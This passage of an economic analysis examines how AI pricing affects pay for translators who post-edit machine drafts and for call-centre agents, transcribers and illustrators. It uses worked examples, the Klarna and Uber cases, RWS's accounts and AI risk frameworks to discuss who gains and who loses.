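If machine translation became more expensive, translators who work from scratch would gain because they compete with it. But a translator who corrects machine drafts supplies part of the same product, so a higher price for the draft leaves less money for the correction. Economists call such goods complements. Petrol and large cars are another example, since people buy fewer large cars when petrol becomes expensive.

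If a corrected draft is as good as a translation from scratch, an agency will pay for both the draft and its correction no more than it would pay for translating from scratch. The most it will pay the corrector is therefore *r* − *m*. With a from-scratch rate of €0.09, the limits are:

| Price of the draft per word | Most the agency would pay the corrector per word |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | €0.09 |
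| €0.02 | €0.07 |
| €0.04 | €0.05 |
| €0.06 | €0.03 |

Correctors now get about €0.05 a word, and agencies could keep paying that until the draft cost €0.04. But an agency might cut their pay sooner. For example, an agency might sell post-edited text for €0.08 a word and pay the translator €0.05 to correct it. If drafts began to cost €0.01 a word, the agency would have to accept a smaller margin, charge the client more or cut the translator's rate. A cut to €0.04 would reduce her pay for the same work by 20 percent. Freelancers have little bargaining power, so they might well bear some of the increase.

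Some clients would not pay for a translation from scratch at any likely price. A shop that values the translation of its product descriptions at €0.08 a word will pay that much but not €0.09. If the shop is charged the extra cent for the draft, the corrector loses the job and no translator is hired to do it from scratch.

Clients who use raw machine output would also have no more reason to hire a corrector if the machine's price rose. They pay for the draft either way, so adding a correction still costs the same €0.05. They would switch only if the machine became so expensive that they preferred a translation from scratch, or no translation at all.

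The same person often both translates from scratch and corrects drafts. An experienced translator could go back to translating from scratch and might end up better off. Someone whom an agency hired only to correct drafts, because she charged little or had little training, would lose work and have no earlier translation work to return to.

### Downloadable models limit price rises

Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. If an AI company charges much more than it costs to run a similar downloadable model, customers can switch to that model. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* attributes Google's emphasis on low prices at the launch of Gemini 3.6 Flash to open-source models and complaints from business customers.

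Higher chip rents would still raise costs for customers who run a model on rented chips, but from a very low level. Suppose a chip rents for $5 an hour and produces 500 tokens a second. A 1,000-word translation of 1,500 tokens would take three seconds and cost about 0.4 cents. If the rent rose tenfold, the translation would cost about 4 cents, roughly what Google now charges for the same job on its flagship models.

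A downloaded model may be worse than the newest commercial ones, but it only has to save the translator time, as the small adapted model did in the experiment with Margaret Atwood's novel. The speech recogniser Whisper and the image generator Stable Diffusion have also been free to download since 2022. People who already have copies of a model can keep using them even if its developer stops releasing new ones.

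Businesses that want to save on AI seem to look for cheaper AI first. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of the work. A commentator cited by Moneywise says some Chinese models cost up to 30 times less than the leading American ones. At that difference, an agency that switched from a leading American model could absorb a thirtyfold increase in the Chinese model's price and pay no more than it does now.

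### Klarna's return to human agents

Some companies have gone back to using people for work they had automated. In early 2024, for example, the Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer service chatbot, which it said did the work of 700 agents. A year later it was recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed "lower quality" on too much attention to cost (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

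Moneywise writes that Klarna laid off 700 customer service staff and then had to hire them back, but Siemiatkowski denies that anyone at Klarna lost their job. He says that the company outsourced less and didn't replace people who left (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*).

The return also started small, with two freelance agents. Siemiatkowski said in an interview that OODA Loop excerpted that the chatbot was still handling about 1.3 million customer requests a month. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

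In May 2025, Klarna offered the new agents a starting rate of 400 kronor an hour, about $41. The starting rate was still 400 kronor in June 2026, according to the job advertisement *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2026). The agents are self-employed and supply their own computers and headsets. If social contributions, holidays and other costs an employer would normally cover took 30 percent, they would be left with 280 kronor an hour. An older advertisement for the same role offered bonuses that could raise pay to 1,000 kronor an hour, but in June 2026 Klarna described its bonus scheme as still "in the works".

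It is hard to tell whether this is a recovery in pay, because the sources don't give the earlier pay of Klarna's outsourced agents. The job has also changed, since the chatbot answers routine questions and the freelancers take complicated cases that need patience and judgement. Klarna looks for experienced professionals or university students in at least their second year. The rate may therefore reflect harder work, as it did for the bookkeeping clerks.

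Klarna went back to people because of quality, while its chatbot was still cheap. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) likewise attributes rehiring at Klarna and Ford to AI that didn't deliver the expected results. This is a precedent for buyers who start to demand better quality, but it applies to translation only where the buyer notices poor work.

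Goldman Sachs research cited by Moneywise comes closer to showing a price effect. It found that human call-centre agents could cost less than AI ones. Telephone calls use many more tokens than texts. Google bills users of its live speech model for the whole conversation so far again at every turn. A ten-minute call with 20 exchanges of equal length therefore uses about 157,500 billed input tokens and 7,500 tokens of spoken output. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the call costs 56 cents, or about $3.40 an hour.

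A freelancer at Klarna's rate costs 12 times as much as the AI, but a call-centre worker in a poor country may cost no more than the AI does. A translator who corrects 700 words an hour uses about 2.5 cents' worth of direct machine translation in that time. If AI prices rose, some call-centre work could therefore return to people long before ordinary translation did.

### What Uber's fares suggest

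Uber is a useful comparison for AI prices because it used investors' money to keep fares low while it won customers, then charged more. Taxi drivers were in much the same position as translators who work from scratch, because they competed with a subsidised service and could win back passengers when it became more expensive. Uber's own drivers were more like post-editors, because they could work only as part of the service.

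A higher fare doesn't necessarily raise an Uber driver's hourly pay. Suppose a driver completes six $15 trips in three hours and keeps 75 percent of each fare, which comes to $22.50 an hour. Uber then raises the fare to $18 and lets him keep the same share. Some passengers stop using the service and the better pay attracts more drivers, so he gets only five trips in three hours and still earns $22.50 an hour. If Uber had kept the whole increase, he would have earned $18.75 an hour from those five trips. Rev, for example, passed little of its price increase on to its lowest-paid transcribers.

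The comparison with drivers makes post-editors' prospects look better than they are, because a fare pays for the driver's work. When Google doubles the price of a model, none of the extra money goes to the person who corrects the draft.

The sums are also very different. A passenger whose fare doubles from $15 to $30 may well take a taxi or the bus instead. When the price of Argon doubled, the cost of translating 1,000 words rose by less than 2 cents. An agency manager might not notice that increase on a job for which the agency pays a corrector €50.

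### When would pay recover?

Higher AI prices alone could restore from-scratch rates only if every model that produces a useful draft became too expensive, including those that agencies can download. Ordinary price increases are unlikely to do that. A severe and lasting chip shortage could, as could a law that made using such models very costly.

A recovery in pay would also depend on how much translation clients kept ordering. If agencies replaced post-editing at €0.05 a word with translation from scratch at €0.09, translators' total income would still fall if clients ordered less than 56 percent as many words as before. Translating from scratch takes longer than post-editing, so total hours of work would fall only if orders dropped below about 60 percent of their earlier volume, based on the average speed-up in Terribile's records.

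Even if orders did not fall, translators with too little work might compete for them and keep the rate down. Long contracts, and clients who remember €0.05 as the normal price, could delay a recovery further.

Illustration comes closest to meeting these conditions. A client may need to generate dozens of images to get a usable one, and the cheapest human work already costs about as much as a few attempts on an expensive model. A client who gave up on AI could commission a drawing at the usual fee. But some clients could switch to image generators that run on a home computer, which would limit the recovery, and illustrators would probably get more commissions before their fees rose.

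Transcription would need a larger price increase. The price would have to rise a hundredfold for medical dictation, and free speech recognition is already good enough for many recordings. Direct machine translation would need the largest increase, about 1,100 times at typical rates. However, when the draft saves the translator almost no time, an agency might give up the machine after a modest price increase, but only if translators refused to correct its drafts for less than they earn per hour translating from scratch.

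## Who gains and who loses?

When an agency orders post-editing instead of translation from scratch, its clients probably save most of what the translator loses. The company that supplies the AI gets almost nothing from each job. People who never hired a translator may gain a lot, while the losses fall on far fewer people, many of whom already had low incomes.

### Following €40

At typical Belgian rates, an agency pays €90 to have 1,000 words translated from scratch and €50 to have them post-edited. The machine draft costs about 4 cents. At the average gross margin of 38 percent that European language companies reported in 2025, the client would pay about €145 for the translation from scratch. The price of the post-edited version depends on the agency, so the table shows four possibilities.

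| What the agency does | New client price | Client | Agency | AI supplier | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old price | €145 | €0 | +€40 | +€0.04 | −€40 |
| Passes on the translator's pay cut | €105 | +€40 | €0 | +€0.04 | −€40 |
| Cuts its price by 40 percent | €87 | +€58 | −€18 | +€0.04 | −€40 |
| Keeps its margin at 38 percent | €81 | +€64 | −€24 | +€0.04 | −€40 |

The translator's rates come from the Belgian survey, and the cost of the draft comes from Google's price list. The margin is an average across many companies, and applying it to this job is an assumption. The client's new price is the least certain figure, but the third row is probably the most accurate, because Slow Boring reported in 2023 that a corrected machine draft cost about 40 percent less than ordinary translation.

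The accounts of RWS, a large British translation company, also suggest that agencies haven't kept most of the saving. Its *Results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025) shows a gross margin of 43.4 percent, down from 46.9 percent the year before, and a 43 percent fall in adjusted pre-tax profit. Shareholders lost too, as the company cut its yearly dividend from 12.45p to 7.05p a share. RWS attributes the lower margin mainly to a shift towards less profitable work, so the lower margin isn't direct evidence that translation clients paid less.

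The next accounts, RWS's *Half Year Report for the Six Months ended 31 March 2026* (2026), show translation and related services separately. Revenue from this segment fell 7 percent to £210.1 million, while its adjusted operating profit rose from £8.7 million to £10.2 million, still less than 5 percent of revenue. If RWS had kept €40 of every €145 on a large part of this work, the profit would probably have been much higher. RWS credits the higher profit to more efficient delivery and lower overheads, and doesn't say whether it paid translators less.

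A platform with more control over its prices may keep more, as Rev may have done when it almost doubled its customer price.

AI suppliers earn more from uncorrected text because there is so much of it. Some money also goes to people who help build the models. RWS's fastest-growing business, TrainAI, recruits people to label data and to test and rate AI systems. The segment that contains it grew 45 percent in a year to £99.4 million. A translator who loses post-editing work could apply for these jobs, but the accounts don't show what they pay.

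### People who never hired a translator

Machine translation allows trade between people who share no language and would never have paid a translator. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu measured this effect on eBay in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade*. In 2014 the site replaced Bing Translator with its own system, at first for English and Spanish. Dizikes reports in *When machine learning packs an economic punch* that the share of Spanish item titles that experts found acceptable rose from 82 to 90 percent. Trade between the countries that could use the new system increased by 10.9 percent. An earlier version of the study put the increase in exports at 17.5 percent.

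No translator lost work when eBay introduced its new translation software, because it replaced another machine translation system. Some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other websites, which would make the gain to society smaller than the gain to eBay's users. Brynjolfsson also warned Dizikes against generalising from this case, because eBay needed to change little else to benefit from the software.

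*The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) estimates that halving the remaining language barrier between two markets would increase trade by about 16 percent. It calls such numbers rough and warns that machine translation could also make the world economy more unequal.

A newer paper, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reports seven randomised experiments on a large retail platform where most sellers are small businesses. Live chat translation raised customers' satisfaction by 5.2 percent. Using a language model to interpret search queries, which shoppers type in many languages, increased sales by 2 to 3 percent. The largest increase, 16.3 percent, came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Customers in the comparison group had no such service.

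Fang and colleagues put the value of the four most clearly successful uses at about $5 per consumer a year. They calculate this from sales, so it doesn't measure the shopper's own benefit. Someone who pays $5 for a phone case worth $6 to her gains only $1. Newer and lower-spending customers gained most, and product returns and ratings did not get worse.

Captions probably bring similar benefits. Rev charges about $119 for a human transcript of an hour-long lecture, while a machine transcript costs about 33 cents. A local history society might never spend $119, so without machine captions, deaf viewers would often have none. Cheap images have new buyers too. On the Chinese site Mihuashi, orders for anime portraits more than tripled after prices fell, mostly because of personal commissions.

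New customers can also create paid work. Suppose a small exporter values a translation at €100. She won't pay €145, but she will pay €87 for a post-edited version. She gains €13, and a translator earns €50 from a job that didn't exist before.

### Who bears the losses

A translator who handles 500,000 words a year at €90 per 1,000 earns €45,000. If all her work becomes post-editing at €50 per 1,000, she loses €20,000 a year unless she can find more work. If she has 100 clients who each order 5,000 words, each client saves about €290 at the 40 percent price cut. Most clients would hardly notice the saving, but the translator might have to leave the trade.

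Women are more at risk of these losses. They make up 77 percent of the freelancers in the European translators' survey and, according to CREATe, 60.8 percent of British illustrators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in high-income countries overall, 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed to AI, compared with 3.9 percent of men's. Exposure means that AI could affect many of the tasks in a job, not that the worker will lose the job.

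Many of those affected also have little income to spare. In CREATe's survey of visual artists, median earnings from self-employed art were £7,500 a year for women and £12,500 for men. The medians were £3,750 for disabled artists and £12,500 for other artists. These figures are for 2023, so AI probably did little to cause the gaps. But a disabled artist who can only work from home may have few other job options when commissions disappear. The same is presumably true of disabled people who transcribe at home, although there seem to be no good figures on how many there are or what they have lost.

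Age affects what people lose. Beginners lose the low-paid jobs that would have taught them the trade. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe research finding that American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 percent, though Danish studies found almost no effect. Older specialists already have clients and a reputation, but they have fewer working years left to recover the cost of retraining. Evidence on displaced telephone operators suggests that older workers' losses can last longer than beginners' losses.

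Freelancers in poorer countries who translate or design for foreign clients online may lose a route out of low local pay. The Financial Times considers them highly exposed to AI, as the Bangladeshi designers in Hasan's interviews were. Averages across all jobs are a poor guide to these freelancers' exposure. Only 0.4 percent of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 5.5 percent in high-income countries.

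The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that companies may have less reason to send work abroad if AI can do it cheaply at home. That would close off a traditional path to development for poorer countries. However, some work is still moving to them. RWS, which has about a fifth of its workforce in India, is expanding its offshore centres even though its total staff fell by 6 percent in a year.

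Workers who want to switch to new digital jobs also start with unequal skills. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* reports that 67 percent of people in developed countries have essential digital skills, compared with 28 percent in developing countries.

Some workers keep their job and their wage but have to work harder. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) draws on interviews with employees of LanguageLine, an American company that provides interpreters by phone. In 2025, LanguageLine introduced an AI program that schedules the interpreters' work. One Spanish interpreter used to have a few minutes between calls and now sometimes has 15 seconds.

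If a call lasts ten minutes and the gap between calls shrinks from three minutes to 15 seconds, an interpreter handles 27 percent more calls an hour. At the same hourly wage, her pay per call falls by 21 percent. A majority of the 161 workers in a union survey reported high burnout. The union is trying to organise these workers, so it has an interest in publicising their complaints, but the survey shows how a job can get worse without the change appearing in wage statistics.

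### Is a lower price a harm?

Translators have no right to a particular price. If another translator moved to town and offered the same work for half as much, clients would gain and the established translator would lose, but few people would say that anyone had wronged her. Economists call her loss a pecuniary externality because it reaches her only through prices. They usually treat such losses differently from harm caused by pollution, or by a mistranslation that injures a patient, because the buyer gains what the seller loses.

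The winners from automation could compensate the losers and still be better off, as its defenders often argue, but only if total gains exceed total losses. In the €40 example, with a 40 percent price cut, the client gains €58, the translator loses €40 and the agency loses €18. The gains equal the losses, so money alone leaves no surplus to share.

The real gain is the time the translator saves. If she translates 500 words an hour and post-editing makes her 66 percent faster, she finishes 1,000 words 48 minutes sooner. If she fills that time with work at her old pay of €45 an hour, she earns €36 and her net loss is only €4. The client could then give €4 to the translator and €18 to the agency and still be €36 better off. But if she can't find other work and has no use for the free time, fully compensating her and the agency would take the client's entire gain.

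In practice, clients don't pay this compensation. A freelancer who loses work usually gets no redundancy payment, and a client who saves €290 a year has no reason to find and compensate her. Governments could compensate translators through taxes and benefits or pay for retraining, but Bengio and colleagues note that studies of retraining show mixed results. They add that past automation caused displaced workers significant hardship before many workers' real wages rose strongly in the longer term. Those gains didn't necessarily go to the workers who had been displaced.

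Adding up euros also ignores who receives them. €40 is trivial to a drug company but may pay for a freelancer's groceries. Someone who cares about that difference could oppose the change even if the winners gained more money than the losers lost.

A second objection is that many translators and artists now compete with products made partly from their own work, and were not paid for that use. Unlike a new colleague, who learns the trade herself, these products depend on work that others had already done. Companies trained translation systems on millions of sentences that people had translated, and image generators on artists' pictures.

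Defenders of training AI on translators' work can reply that human translators also learn by reading other people's translations, and that clients often own the texts they paid for. The comparison with human learning is limited, because no apprentice can read everything in the trade and then sell drafts for 4 cents. Even fair payment for training data wouldn't necessarily protect rates, since a translator might receive €500 for her old texts and still lose €20,000 a year in income.

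Who benefits also depends on bargaining power. A translator who relies on one large agency may accept a rate that gives her none of the benefit of working faster, while one with other clients could demand a share. The usual defence of competition assumes that both sides can refuse a bad deal. If the machine saves 48 minutes and the translator's hourly pay still falls, the bargain is a cause as well as the technology. Stronger bargaining rights would change how people divide the saving without losing it, so someone can object to the bargain and still welcome the machine.

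### Automation that saves little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but adds little to productivity. In their account, automating a task reduces demand for the people who did it, but it also lowers costs, which leaves customers with more money to spend and so creates demand for other work.

Suppose a machine replaces an hour of work that cost €45. If running the machine costs €5, the company or its customers have €40 to spend elsewhere. If running it costs €44, the worker loses the same hour, but only €1 is left to spend on things that create work for others. The company might still buy the more expensive machine because it saves €1 an hour.

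Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has a guide to judging how AI systems affect jobs. Part of it, *Step 2*, gives two conditions for the gains to make up for lost work in the same business. The company has to pass on its savings through lower prices or better products, which is less likely under a monopoly, and customers have to buy enough more as a result. If they don't, large enough savings can still create jobs elsewhere in the economy.

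The time needed to correct machine drafts can make them so-so, but their price is too low to do so. The table applies the €40 pay cut to the speed-ups from earlier sections, which come from older systems. It assumes that a translator completes 500 words an hour from scratch and can fill any time she saves with work paid at €45 an hour.

| Work | Time saved per 1,000 words | Value of that time | Translator's gain or loss after the €40 cut |
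|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 68 minutes | €51 | +€11 |
| Average of 11 language pairs | 48 minutes | €36 | −€4 |
| German to Italian, finance | 10 minutes | €7 | −€33 |
| English to Swedish | −9 minutes | −€7 | −€47 |

For the German to Italian texts, most of the €40 comes from the translator's pay rather than from higher productivity. For English to Swedish, society loses nine minutes of work on every 1,000 words, but clients and agencies save money.

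Medical transcription can have the same problem. Employers who halved the usual rate of 8 cents a line saved 4 cents. With the 25 percent speed-up at the Florida hospital, only 1.6 cents of that saving would come from faster work, and the other 2.4 cents would come from lower hourly pay.

If raw machine translation is good enough for the client, it saves two hours of work for 4 cents, a large gain in productivity. The translator loses the whole €90, more than she would lose from post-editing. The client might spend the €145 it saved on a photographer or a web designer, so total demand for labour could recover even though demand for translators didn't.

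### How AI risk assessments treat falling pay

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they class labour market effects as systemic, along with threats to human autonomy. This makes sense for post-editing, because pay can fall even when nobody misuses the software and it doesn't malfunction. Their chapter covers wages and inequality, but the 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one and no longer addresses copyright, so it leaves out much of the dispute over training data.

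*The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database that sorts risks from many earlier lists. A draft of its categories includes one for rising inequality and worse jobs, and another for the loss of the economic and cultural value of human effort. A translator whose rate halves would fit the first, and an illustrator whose style anyone can generate for a few cents would fit the second.

Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* has the description that best matches post-editing. The economic risks it lists include lower wages when more people compete for deskilled jobs, and algorithms taking the most fulfilling tasks and leaving people with the drudgery. The UN's scientific panel on AI made economic implications one of the seven areas of its first report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

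How serious a loss is depends on more than its category. Partnership on AI borrows a test from the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which an impact can be severe because of its scale (how grave the harm is), its scope (how many people it affects) or its "irremediability" (how hard it is to restore those people to their earlier position). A lasting fall in pay can be severe on the third ground even if the yearly loss is moderate and the trade is small.

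Suppose a translator with 20 years left to work earns €5,000 less in the first year after a rate cut. If the gap halves each year, she loses about €10,000 over the rest of her career. If 93 percent of the gap remains each year, as Blanchard and Summers estimated for British unemployment, she loses about €55,000. If the rate never recovers, she loses €100,000. Savings or a temporary second job might cover the €10,000 loss, but probably not the larger ones.

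The possibility of a lasting fall in pay also makes it riskier for governments to wait for better evidence. A five-year delay does little harm if pay soon recovers on its own, but if it doesn't, some of the people and courses needed for a recovery may be gone by the time the evidence is clear.
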